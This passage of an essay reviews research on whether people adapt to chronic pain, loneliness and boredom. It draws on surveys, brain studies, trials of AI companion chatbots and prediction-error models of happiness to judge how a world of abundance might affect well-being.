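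*Chronic pain*, a British study using surveys that have followed people since birth, suggests that people do not adapt completely. Those with chronic pain at 44 were about 0.15 points less satisfied at 46 than others who had been equally satisfied at 42, and they were still less satisfied at 50. But unhappiness may also contribute to pain. *The prospective association between life satisfaction and physical pain* (Macchia, Delaney and Daly, 2025) found that pain and life satisfaction each predicted the other in 22 years of the Australian survey, so some of the dissatisfaction among people in pain may have come before the pain.

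McNamee and Mendolia also calculate that a person in chronic pain would need an extra 730 Australian dollars a day, nine times the average income in their sample, to be as satisfied as someone without it. The figure is so high mainly because income made little difference to people's satisfaction, so it doesn't measure how much they suffer. *Valuing Pain Using the Subjective Wellbeing Method* estimates 56 to 145 US dollars a day for Americans aged 50 and over.

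### Pain compared with difficulty in walking

If people don't get used to pain as they do to other problems, it should lower their happiness for longer than a problem such as difficulty in walking. People expect both to be bad. Health economists value an illness by asking members of the public how many years of full health they would accept in place of, say, ten years with it. Someone who would accept eight values life with the illness at 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8.

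*Using Happiness to Value Health* (Dolan, 2011) compared the values people place on health in hypothetical choices with happiness ratings from Britain and the United States. In the choices, people gave pain and physical functioning at least as much weight as mental health. The happiness ratings were most strongly linked to mental health and energy, and less so to pain and physical functioning. Dolan's explanation is that a question about an illness makes people think about it far more than patients do. For example, people who imagine walking with a cane focus on the cane, which those who use one rarely think about.

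This explanation fits using a cane better than it fits being in pain, because pain is hard to ignore. The analysis may also understate the effect of pain. If a bad back keeps a woman awake and makes her depressed, the analysis will attribute part of the harm to energy and mental health, which Dolan treats as separate parts of health.

Graham, Higuera and Lora (2010), in *Which Health Conditions Cause The Most Unhappiness?*, found that in Latin America, pain and anxiety lowered happiness more than physical problems did. They suggest that people adapt better to a single shock than to constant uncertainty. This fits the idea that pain is an exception to people's usual ability to adapt, but they did not follow anyone over time.

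*Examining the impact of 11 long-standing health conditions* (Wu, Brazier and colleagues, 2015) lists pain among the conditions that most reduce health-related quality of life in Britain. This is partly because pain is one of the five things the study's questionnaire measures. The result does not show that people adapt more slowly to pain than to losing the ability to walk.

### Whether pain is an absolute harm

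In the argument about plenty, an absolute harm is one that hurts without any comparison and does not fade. Chronic pain comes close, but neurologists have described a few patients with brain damage who say they feel pain but do not mind it, a condition called pain asymbolia. *The Consciousness of Pain* attributes the unpleasantness of pain to activity in the limbic system, a group of brain regions involved in emotion. If the sensation can occur without the unpleasantness, only the unpleasantness could be an absolute harm. A treatment could then help by making the same sensation bother the patient less.

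Expectations also affect how people experience pain. People who believe that a dummy pill will help them often report less pain, and the pill seems to reduce the pain itself. A man who expected agony after an operation may be relieved when he only aches, because he is comparing his pain with what he expected. But the ache can still be unpleasant, so the comparison may explain only part of what he feels. The Australian figures are consistent with this, since people's dissatisfaction shrank a little over three years but did not disappear.

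Pain that outlasts its injury can be just as bad even though it no longer signals a need, and healing the tissue will not end it. *Chronic Cancer Pain* defines chronic pain to include both pain that continues after apparent healing and pain with no proven cause. Many people might therefore still be in pain in a world with abundant surgery, unless doctors could also treat the nervous system.

### What medicine could do in 2026

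McNamee and Mendolia note that standard medical care does not relieve many forms of chronic pain, and that treatment consists largely of teaching patients to manage it themselves. Many self-management programmes draw on cognitive behavioural therapy, which encourages more helpful thoughts and attitudes. These programmes try to help patients adapt to the pain, but it is uncertain how well they work.

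The main advance in drugs has been against acute pain. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration approved suzetrigine, a non-opioid. It blocks a sodium channel, a pore that nerve cells need to send pain signals towards the spinal cord. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the approval followed two trials of 1,100 patients each, who were having a tummy tuck or a bunion operation. More than 1.6 million Americans had taken the drug by November 2026 (Wilder, *Vertex Pharmaceuticals Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, 2026). A rival, LTG-001, has also had good results in a mid-stage trial (GMJ News, *Latigo’s non-opioid pain drug shows promise in mid-stage trial*, 2026), and its makers may apply for approval in 2027 or 2028.

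Evidence that suzetrigine helps with chronic pain is much weaker. Fierce Biotech's *Vertex passes neuropathic pain test, teeing up pivotal trials* reports that in a trial of 192 people with nerve pain caused by diabetes, average pain fell by 2.11 to 2.26 points on an 11-point scale over 12 weeks. But the patients who did not get suzetrigine took another painkiller rather than a placebo, so some of the improvement may have come from expectation, or from pain that would have eased anyway.

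Larger placebo-controlled trials are under way, and FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT06628908* lists May 2027 as the completion date for one. Even if the trials succeed, the drug may do little for patients whose pain depends on sensitisation in the brain and spinal cord, because it acts on nerves outside them.

### Whether relief would last

If everyone could have a cure, the woman with the bad back would gain from it permanently, because in Frederick and Loewenstein's formula, feeling = c + (X − AL), her pain has a constant, c, of −2. Compare her with a man whose pain has no constant. Pain has lowered X from 0 to −2 for both of them, and has lasted so long that their adaptation level, AL, is also −2. A doctor cures both, and half of the remaining relief fades each day.

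| | Before the cure | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain has a constant of −2 | −2 | +2 | +1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Pain has no constant | 0 | +2 | +1 | +0.5 | 0 |

After the cure, the two feel the same, and their relief fades at the same speed. But she has permanently gained two points and he has gained nothing, so we can't judge how much harm the cure removed by how much relief people feel. Dolan is probably right that someone who could suddenly walk freely would soon take it for granted, but that doesn't show whether they would be better off than before. To find out, researchers have to compare how people feel after the cure with how they felt while in pain.

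Few studies have measured how satisfaction changes when pain or disability ends, and they suggest that recovery only partly reverses the loss. In McNamee and Mendolia's equation, someone who is in pain now and was in pain for one of the previous three years is 0.132 points less satisfied. If the pain has ended, the loss is 0.065, about half as large. In a working paper on disability in Australia, Mavromaras and co-workers found that satisfaction rose less when a disability ended than it had fallen when the disability began, and that the gain faded sooner. The abstract of the published version, *The dynamic effect of disability on work and subjective well being*, does not repeat this result. The difference may be partly because a cure cannot restore a career or marriage that broke down during the illness, a loss that preventing the pain would have avoided.

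Curing chronic pain would raise a country's average life satisfaction modestly. If 6 per cent of people have chronic pain and each loses between 0.09 and 0.78 points, curing them all would raise the average by 0.005 to 0.05 points. McNamee and Mendolia cite an estimate that about 30 per cent of Australians have chronic pain, which would make the gain 0.03 to 0.23 points. Life satisfaction may also be the wrong measure. A man who has accepted his back pain might rate his life at 8 both before and after a cure, even though his back no longer hurts when he gets out of bed.

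## Whether people get used to isolation

An observer could measure isolation by counting a person's visits and conversations. Loneliness is the distress of having less or poorer contact than one wants. Either can occur without the other, as with a contented hermit or a lonely student in a crowded hall.

Loneliness is a gap between the company a person wants and the company they get, but it is a relative harm only if people who get less come to want less. Suppose a man who likes ten hours of company a week takes a job at a remote weather station, where he gets two. He will have adapted if he comes to want only two, but if he still wants ten, he will be eight hours short for as long as he works there. Hunger is also a gap, between the food a person has eaten and the food their body needs, but it isn't relative in this way, because starving people do not come to need less and less. We therefore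 have to find out whether isolated people come to want less company.

People differ in how much company they want. *A Behavioral Taxonomy of Loneliness in Humans and Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* distinguishes loneliness from introversion, a preference for little company. Feeling isolated often predicts low well-being, but introversion rarely does.

### Loneliness as a signal like hunger

The American psychologist John Cacioppo argued that loneliness evolved as a warning. An ancestor who lost touch with her group also lost its food, help and protection. If being alone felt bad, she had a reason to return, and the feeling could stop once she did. *Affective Neuroscience of Loneliness* calls this the most established theory of loneliness.

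If loneliness is a warning, as Cacioppo argued, it should continue until a person has company again, because a warning that faded after a week would leave her in danger. Rayo and Becker's model implies instead that people get used to isolation they cannot escape. A third possibility is that the warning works for a while and then goes wrong, as pain may do when it becomes chronic.

| | First days alone | After months alone | When company returns |
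|---|---|---|---|
| People adapt | Lonely | Less lonely, and wants less company | Pleased, then used to it |
| The signal works like hunger | Increasingly lonely | Still lonely, and still wants company | Soon satisfied |
| The signal goes wrong | Increasingly lonely | Still lonely, but wary of people | Still lonely, at least at first |

### Ten hours without company

Tomova and colleagues (2020) directly compared isolation with hunger in *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*. Their participants were 40 healthy adults aged 18 to 40, who had 12 close relationships on average. Each spent one day alone from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m., without email, social media or fiction. On another day they fasted for ten hours.

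After the day alone, 36 of the 40 felt lonelier. They also craved company and were less happy. Fasting also left them less happy, and it made them crave food. Their craving for company averaged 66 out of 100, against 80 for food, and varied more from person to person. In a second experiment, reported in *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, loneliness and the desire for company rose with each hour alone, though the effect of fasting on hunger was nearly twice as large.

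Tomova's team also scanned people's brains while showing them pictures of their favourite foods, their favourite social activities and flowers. The researchers looked at a part of the midbrain that responds when people crave food or drugs. Across the whole region, the response to social pictures was no higher after isolation than after fasting. In the parts of the midbrain most sensitive to reward and novelty, it was higher after isolation than after fasting, but not significantly higher than on an ordinary day. The response to food pictures after fasting was not significantly higher than on an ordinary day either, so the scans may have been too imprecise to detect the change.

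In another test, they trained a program to tell pictures of food from pictures of flowers using the brain activity of hungry people. After isolation, it told social pictures from flowers with 54 per cent accuracy, slightly better than chance, but its accuracy was 53 per cent on an ordinary day. The evidence that loneliness resembles hunger therefore comes more from what people reported than from the scans.

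These experiments cannot show whether loneliness fades over months. The participants were used to plenty of company, so a day alone was a sharp drop that would feel bad even if they would later adapt. They also knew the day would end. But under the treadmill theory, loneliness should be worst at the start, and it was still rising hours later.

### Mice kept alone for days

Researchers can isolate mice for longer. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult sisters that had lived together, kept each one alone for up to five days, and then reunited them for ten minutes. The longer the mice had been alone, the more time they spent together. This rebound stopped growing after the fifth day, and an hour of reunion satisfied the need that had built up over the five days. All six strains of mice showed the rebound,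 but some much more strongly than others, so genes affect how much an animal minds being alone.

Liu and colleagues traced this behaviour to two groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that also regulates hunger and thirst. One group was active while a mouse was alone and fell quiet as soon as it had company. The other became active when the mouse was reunited with others. When the researchers used light to switch on the "isolation" cells in mice that already had company, the mice sought more contact. They also avoided the chamber where these cells were switched on, which suggests that the activity was unpleasant. Switching the cells off in isolated mice made the rebound smaller.

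This is good evidence that mice have a regulated need for company, and they showed no sign of getting used to isolation over the five days. The rebound grew and then levelled off, but it should have shrunk if they were adapting. Rodents behave differently after longer isolation, however. *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence*, a review of animal research, reports that the effects of chronic isolation appear after at least two weeks and get worse with time. It suggests dividing short from long isolation at the point where animals stop being friendlier than usual to others and become antisocial.

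### Why some lonely people withdraw

Lonely people can go through a similar change. They often expect rejection, read hostility into harmless remarks and keep away from others. This is the main objection to Cacioppo's theory that loneliness, like hunger, is a signal, and that it evolved to bring people together. Hunger does not make people avoid food, so if the theory were right, loneliness should not make them avoid company.

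Cacioppo's followers reply that being around other people can be dangerous. *This too shall pass?* explains that people without allies have more to fear from an attack, so loneliness may have evolved to make people want both to reconnect and to protect themselves. Caution could help someone who has just been driven out of a group. But if it lasts, she may seem cold, other people may avoid her, and their avoidance will confirm her fears. According to *Affective Neuroscience of Loneliness*, Cacioppo thought the response was useful in the short term and harmful in the long term.

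The reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If loneliness can make people either seek company or avoid it, both behaviours fit the theory unless it specifies when to expect each. The evidence for wariness is also mixed. Simply Psychology's *How Loneliness Undermines Close Relationships And Persists Over Time* describes research in which people who doubted their partner's regard and care became lonelier. But *Loneliness is not associated with attention interference of negative social information* reports four studies in which negative social information distracted lonely people no more than others, as it should have if they were constantly watching for threats.

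Tomova's participants who had felt lonelier in ordinary life craved company less after their ten hours alone, with a correlation of −0.37. Their weaker craving fits a faulty signal of the need for company better than it fits contented adaptation, because they counted as lonelier by saying they lacked company, and they were still distressed. The evidence is thin, however, because Tomova had chosen well-connected people, and the loneliest of them scored only 47 out of 80 on the loneliness scale.

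### Loneliness that lasts for years

Most people feel lonely at some time and get over it by finding company, but for others the loneliness lasts. In a 2020 meta-analysis of long-term studies covering more than 80,000 people, the psychologist Marcus Mund and colleagues found that differences in loneliness between people are about as stable as differences in personality. Average loneliness hardly changed between adolescence and old age.

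Someone who is lonelier than others at 30 is therefore likely to be lonelier at 40 too. She may still have too few friends and never have got used to it, or she may be lonely by temperament, much as each person has their own hedonic baseline. *Loneliness and preferences for objects in light versus dark background lighting* cites genetic studies that linked loneliness more closely to neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and low, than to any other major personality trait. If temperament is the main cause, more company would help her less than we might expect.

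Prisoners in solitary confinement can spend years with almost no company. Psychiatrists have described panic and hallucinations in prisoners they interviewed, although many of them were suing over their treatment. In 2010 Colorado's prison service published a study of about 250 men who took psychological tests over a year, some in solitary confinement and others elsewhere in the system. On average, the men in solitary did not get worse, and every group improved somewhat at first. Critics objected that many had already spent time in segregation cells before the first test, so the harm might have come earlier.

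Even if the Colorado results are right, they do not show that people get used to being alone. A man whose loneliness stays at 7 out of 10 all year has not adapted to it, even though it has not got worse. Solitary confinement also takes away activity and control over daily life, so it would be hard to tell how much of any distress came from a lack of company.

Widowed people in the German panel eventually regained most or all of their life satisfaction. But many had children and friends, and some found new partners, so they may have recovered because they replaced some of the company they had lost, as Cacioppo's theory would predict. A widow might also rate her life as highly as before and still feel lonely every evening. To learn whether people adapt to isolation itself, researchers would have to compare widowed people who found new company with those who did not, and ask about their feelings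 as well as their life satisfaction.

The term "absolute" therefore fits isolation less well than it fits pain. Some people are content with little company, so isolation is not in itself an absolute harm. Unwanted isolation probably comes close to being one for most people. It hurts even when people don't compare their friendships with others', it gets worse over hours, and there is no good evidence that people's need for company shrinks to match what they have. But the evidence that it keeps hurting for years is much weaker than the evidence that it hurts for a day.

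### Whether plenty would bring company

A world of plenty would remove some causes of loneliness and could add to others. The World Health Organization lists poor health, low income and living alone among the causes in *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025). Abundance would remove low income and much poor health. But more people could afford a home without sharing it with parents or lodgers, so more of them might live alone. People would also have more free time to meet, but would lose the colleagues they now see every day without arranging it.

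The WHO's Commission on Social Connection estimated in 2025 that one person in six is lonely, with rates of about 24 per cent in low-income countries and 11 per cent in high-income ones. Data on isolation are more limited, but it affects up to a third of older adults and a quarter of adolescents. The commission also linked loneliness to 871,000 deaths a year. WHO's *From loneliness to social connection* (2025) dates that figure to 2014–2019.

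So far, wealth has not made the richest countries the loneliest. The comparison does not prove that wealth reduces loneliness, because rich and poor countries differ in many other ways. Even if wealth does reduce loneliness, and every country's rate fell to that of today's rich countries, one person in nine would still be lonely.

People often meet because they need each other's help, which is one reason plenty might not bring them together. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people lose a source of help that is always available. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random. About 84 per cent said they used ChatGPT mostly to get things done. Giving up AI reduced loneliness and increased social interaction. If people had been spending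 the time AI saved them with friends, giving it up should have made them lonelier.

Those who gave it up for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also met more people in person and spent no less time working. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to a chatbot. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16, although only 442 people answered that survey.

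An effect of 0.10 is small. It would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The participants knew what they had given up and may have expected to become more sociable. Their mood did not improve either. Still, Zhao and colleagues assigned people at random, so the result is reasonable evidence that a machine that makes other people's help unnecessary can also reduce contact with them. In a post-scarcity world, machines would do far more of what people now ask of each other, so people would need other reasons to meet.

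### Artificial companions

If people could not find enough human company, talking to machines might help. Even a single conversation with a chatbot seems to reduce loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) found that talking to an artificial companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The companion also reduced loneliness over a week of use.

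Later, longer trials were less encouraging. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes one in which the university's researchers randomly assigned 296 first-term students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. The students texted another new student they did not know, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9 per cent among those who texted a student, and by about 2 per cent in each of the other groups.

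Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, and students were in a better mood after chatting with it than after writing in their journals. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that students who chatted with Sam missed the chance to give support as well as receive it. That would explain why Sam helped less than a human partner, but the trial did not test it. Human partners may also have helped more because students might meet them in person.

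In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on the loneliness or relationships of the 183 participants. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

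People also get used to artificial companions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered the internal workings of a language model to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. They had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the versions that sought a relationship more engaging than the colder ones by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth conversation the difference was 4 points. Yet as the weeks passed, people became sadder about conversations ending, especially with the warmer versions. Four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to their mental or social health.

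Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less. In Cacioppo's terms, the model would be like a food that people keep eating although it never satisfies their hunger. But sadness at parting rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model, so the rise may partly reflect the end of a routine.

Surveys of people who choose to use AI companions show worse results than the trials, but they are harder to interpret. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 93 per cent had at least one strong in-person friendship. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier. Gallup's researchers warned that they could not tell whether AI made young people lonely or lonely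 young people turned to AI.

A companion that has no effect on loneliness could produce the same pattern. Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely, and that half of the lonely and a quarter of the rest use a companion. Then 100 of the 300 users are lonely (33 per cent), compared with 100 of the 700 others (14 per cent). Users are more than twice as likely to be lonely, even though the companion has affected no one. A companion that helped a little could still look harmful in such a survey.

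Studies that follow people over time give only partial evidence of cause. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who still used it intensively spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. 404 Media describes another study, in which Dunigan Folk and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 people four times over a year. Greater chatbot use predicted more loneliness later, and loneliness predicted greater chatbot use, though both effects were small. Something else, such as losing a job or a partner, could still have caused both the chatbot use and the loneliness.

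In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier, but participants chose how long to talk, so this result is a correlation too. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT was the reason because every group used it.

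The randomised trials therefore give little evidence that moderate use makes people much lonelier or that a chatbot can replace a friend. They mostly tested people who had other company available. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the student trial, thinks companions might do more for isolated people, such as some elderly adults. Newer models have also surpassed those used in the trials, and a better companion might remember more and converse more naturally. If Li is right about what the students missed, it would also have to need something from its users to replace a friend.

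## What boredom is and what it does

Healthy people with plenty of company can still be bored. Boredom would be a lasting problem in a world of plenty only if people never got used to it, so we need to know what causes it and whether that cause would persist. A bored person wants to be engaged, which distinguishes boredom from several similar states.

| State | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
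| Boredom | Wanting to be engaged and failing to be | A passenger on a delayed train rereads the safety notice because his phone is flat |
| Contentment | Thinking that life meets one's standards | A teacher is happy with her life, even while a staff meeting bores her |
| Apathy | Having little wish to do anything | A man leaves the novels he used to love unopened and doesn't miss them |
| Idleness | Doing nothing useful | A student lies on the grass all afternoon watching clouds |
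| Rest | Stopping in order to recover | A runner lies down after a race |
| Torpor | Living with little striving or event | A retired man watches television for years and goes out only to buy food |

Idleness and torpor are behaviours, and people can feel good or bad during them. The retired man is bored only if he wishes he were doing something more absorbing. Trudel, Risko and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point* that each person has a range of mental engagement that suits them, and place relaxation at the bottom of that range. A relaxed person makes little effort and doesn't want more to do. So we cannot tell from how little happens in a quiet utopia whether its people would be bored.

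### Failed attention and missing meaning

The psychologists Erin Westgate and Timothy Wilson argue in *Boring thoughts and bored minds* (2018) that either of two mismatches is enough to cause boredom. A task may demand more or less attention than a person has to give, or it may serve no goal the person values. A man sorting screws may be bored because the work needs too little attention, and a student may be bored because she cannot follow a lecture. A clerk copying out references may be bored because he sees no point in it.

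Westgate and Wilson tested both parts. They had people play a kind of air traffic controller, and Trudel and colleagues report that boredom was highest when the task was very easy or very hard. *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs* (Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues, 2021) reports that Westgate and Wilson made a task less boring by letting people earn donations to charity, without changing the task itself.

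Success does not prevent boredom. In a study that Trudel and colleagues describe, people played rock, paper, scissors against a computer and either won every round or lost every round. People who felt they had either a lot of control or very little were the most bored. If machines guaranteed that everything people tried would work, people might be as bored as if they always failed.

### The cost of missing something better

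In 2013 the psychologist Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed a different explanation. According to *Kurzban et al. on opportunity cost models of mental fatigue*, a forum summary, a task feels more boring when the person could be doing something more rewarding with the same mental resources. Filing papers should therefore be more boring when there is a party next door.

Agrawal and colleagues developed this into a mathematical model, in which boredom reflects the value of exploring. They write the value of an action as

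total value = expected reward + value of information

Information has value if it could improve later choices. A task stops providing such information once a person has mastered it, and never provides any if it is too random to learn. Meanwhile, trying something else becomes more valuable, because the alternatives may have changed since the person last looked.

Their example has one option that is always worth 1 and another that starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 each turn, with equal probability. Suppose these are the lunches at a woman's usual café and at a rival across the road. The expected value of the rival's lunch stays at 0, but the longer she stays away, the further its actual value may have moved from 0.

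| Days since she last knew the rival's quality | Chance that it is now better than her usual café | Expected gain on each later day if she checks and moves only if it is better |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 31% | 0.44 |
| 16 | 40% | 1.17 |

She loses 1 on average by checking, because she gives up a lunch worth 1 for one with an expected value of 0. After two days away, she would need four more lunches to make up that loss. After 16 days, she would need only one. In this model, her growing boredom with her usual café reflects the growing value of crossing the road to check.

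Agrawal and colleagues support the model with experiments by Geana and others, in which people guessed the next number in a series. In one version the numbers clustered around an average that people could learn, in another they were random, and in a third the computer showed people the answer first. When people could switch between versions, they spent the most time on the learnable one, although they would have earned more by staying with the one that showed them the answers.

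### Where these accounts disagree

Westgate and Wilson explain boredom by how well a task fits a person's attention and goals. In Kurzban's account, boredom also depends on what else the person could be doing. In another of Geana's experiments, people who expected a more interesting task later found their current one more boring, even though they could not switch early. This fits Kurzban's account better. But thinking about the later task may also have distracted people from the current one, and Westgate and Wilson would expect that distraction to bore them.

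The accounts would differ more sharply in a world that never changed. Suppose a man has mastered every activity and knows exactly what each will bring. In Agrawal's model, he has nothing to gain by exploring, so he should not be bored. Westgate and Wilson's model predicts that he will be bored for as long as everything is too easy for him. Danckert, Mugon and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a God who has finished creating the universe and may have no goals left worth pursuing. Agrawal's prediction seems less plausible, but nobody has tested either prediction on people who had run out of things to learn.

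Agrawal and colleagues also separate boredom from fatigue. They expect easy, repetitive tasks to bore people and difficult ones to tire them, because people doing difficult tasks benefit from pausing to think over what they have learned. But they cite a result that does not fit well with this: Milyavskaya and others found that a task designed to be boring made people feel more fatigued than one designed to be effortful. The participants may have used the words loosely, or the two feelings may be less distinct than they are in the model.

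On all these accounts, boredom could be useful. Elpidorou (2018), in *The bored mind is a guiding mind*, argues that boredom moves people to pursue a new goal when the current one no longer satisfies them. If that is its function, boredom should continue until they find one, much as hunger continues until people eat. In experiments, boredom does increase the longer people spend on the same easy task, whereas it would fade if they adapted to it.

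But these experiments last minutes or hours. Over years, people might come to want less engagement. In Trudel and colleagues' theory, the comfortable range can shift with experience, and they suggest that some people are often bored because their range has moved too high. If the range can rise, it could presumably also fall, which would let people adapt to a quiet life. The theory still needs testing, and they have not followed anyone to see how the range changes.

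### Happiness as prediction error

If boredom sets in when there is nothing left to learn, happiness may depend on learning too. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose a formula for programs that learn by trial and error, like those of Dubey and colleagues:

happiness = r + γ × V(after) − V(before)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and V is its estimate of all the reward still to come. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The result is the *prediction error*, the amount by which things have turned out better than the agent expected. In one of their examples, an air passenger receives a free drink just as she hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a small reward, but her estimate of the reward still to come has fallen sharply, so she is unhappy.

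Suppose γ is 0, so only the current reward matters. An agent that expects no reward starts to receive 10 at every step, and each time it moves its expectation halfway towards 10.

| Step | Reward | Expected reward | Prediction error | Expectation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | +10 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | +5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.5 | +2.5 | 8.75 |

By the third step the reward is the same size, but the agent's happiness is only a quarter of what it was at the first. If the reward then failed to arrive, the prediction error would be −8.75. The arithmetic matches the earlier formula for the adaptation level, with an expectation in place of the level that feels neutral.

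Daswani and Leike prove that if an agent knows its world, its expected happiness is zero, however good that world is. If the estimate V(before) is correct, it equals the average of r + γ × V(after), so the difference between the two is zero on average. As in Rayo and Becker's model, only luck can make the agent happy or unhappy.

An average of zero is neutral, and boredom is unpleasant, so this result does not predict that people in a predictable utopia would be bored. Another of their results is closer to boredom. An agent can follow one course of action while learning the value of the best one. Suppose an agent knows that the best activity is worth 10 but keeps doing one worth 6. Its happiness is −4 every time, and experience does not improve it, because the agent's estimate of the best activity is already correct.

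It could be true both that people adapt to nearly everything and that they would still be bored by plenty. Someone could get used to every reward they receive and still be dissatisfied as long as they knew of something better to do. Doing it would end the dissatisfaction, so this gives reason to expect lasting boredom only where people cannot take up the better option or keep failing to.

Low expectations could have the opposite effect. An agent that always expected 6 and received 10 would have a happiness of +4 forever. But like Dubey and colleagues' easily satisfied agent, it might never look for anything better. Daswani and Leike show that a more optimistic agent can end up happier, because it puts up with one bad step to reach a better place.

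### Experiments on momentary happiness

In 2014 Robb Rutledge and colleagues published an experiment in which 18,420 people played a game on their phones. Each player made 30 choices between a guaranteed number of points and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, they rated how happy they were at that moment.

Daswani and Leike used these data to test their definition. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with people's ratings, compared with 0.60 for the formula that Rutledge's team had fitted to human data. But a formula that only added up recent rewards reached 0.59. The average reward in the game was close to zero, so an unexpectedly good outcome was nearly always a large reward. The experiment therefore could not show whether people were happy because a reward was large or because it was better than expected.

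Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, separated learning from reward. They asked 75 people to bet repeatedly on one of two racing cars. The screen showed how many points, from 10 to 80, each car would earn them if it won, but people had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win. The points were unrelated to the chances of winning, so seeing them didn't help people choose a car the next time.

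When the same car remained the favourite throughout, people rated their happiness at 64 out of 100 on average after a win and 35 after a loss. The ratings depended more on how surprising the win or loss was than on how the points compared with what people expected. But people did care about points when choosing, and they chose the less likely winner 61 per cent of the time when it was the better bet because it offered more points.

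Blain and Rutledge conclude that happiness tracked what people needed to learn, not the size of the reward. The evidence for learning is weaker than the evidence against reward size, because a simpler formula based on recent wins and losses, however surprising they were, fitted the happiness ratings about as well. People may just have enjoyed winning. Blain and Rutledge also mention no payment beyond the £10 for taking part, so winning 80 points may have felt little different from winning 10.

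Their own formula also implies that people enjoy wins they expect. If P is the chance of winning that a person had estimated, then in the version with a constant favourite a win changes their happiness by

0.74 × (P − 0.5) + 1.32 × (1 − P)

measured in standard deviations of that person's ratings. A surprising win, with P at 0.2, adds 0.83, while one with P at 0.8 adds 0.49. If we extend the formula to a certain win, it still adds 0.37. Daswani and Leike's definition would give zero. A world in which good things happened reliably might therefore be less exciting than one with surprises and still feel good.

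### Mood over minutes and well-being over years

Happiness in the car game depended mainly on the last six or seven races, which took about a minute. Before fitting their formulas, Blain and Rutledge put each person's ratings on a common scale, which removed the differences between cheerful and gloomy people. The formulas therefore describe how mood rises and falls around a person's average, but do not explain the average itself. Daswani and Leike admit that their definition does not explain why people have different baselines either.

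Prediction error does not account well for life satisfaction over years. Unemployed people stay dissatisfied, and Swedish lottery winners stay more satisfied, long after their situation has stopped surprising them. These findings concern satisfaction, so they do not rule out the theory for hedonic level. But nobody has shown that a formula fitted to a minute of a betting game also describes how people feel over a decade.

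The theory may be more useful for explaining what people choose to do. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that people pick goals that they expect to go better than their present estimate of them:

appeal of a goal = what it is really worth − what the person currently thinks it is worth

A goal that is already easy has little appeal because the person's estimate is about right, and so does an impossible goal, because the person will make no progress. Once someone has found the way through a maze, they have no reason to stay at the exit or walk the same route again.

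Gershman cites an experiment in which 4- and 5-year-olds could fetch pencils from a wall. When an adult asked for a pencil, most children took one within easy reach. When the adult suggested making a game of it, they tended to jump for the higher ones. If adults are similar, people with everything they need would keep inventing difficulties for themselves and would be unlikely to become lethargic.

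The theory covers what people pursue but not how they feel afterwards, and that gap matters here. Gershman links the theory to hedonic adaptation partly through Brickman's inconclusive study of lottery winners. Gershman's fuller version also gives some weight to a goal's whole value. Under that version, an agent still prefers better outcomes after it has learned everything, so a person might return to a favourite walk long after it has stopped surprising them.

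### Electric shocks and short videos

People who have nothing to do will sometimes choose something unpleasant. In 2014 Timothy Wilson and colleagues left people alone in a room for 15 minutes with only their thoughts and a button that gave them an electric shock. The participants had tried the shock beforehand and said they would pay to avoid another. Even so, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed the button at least once.

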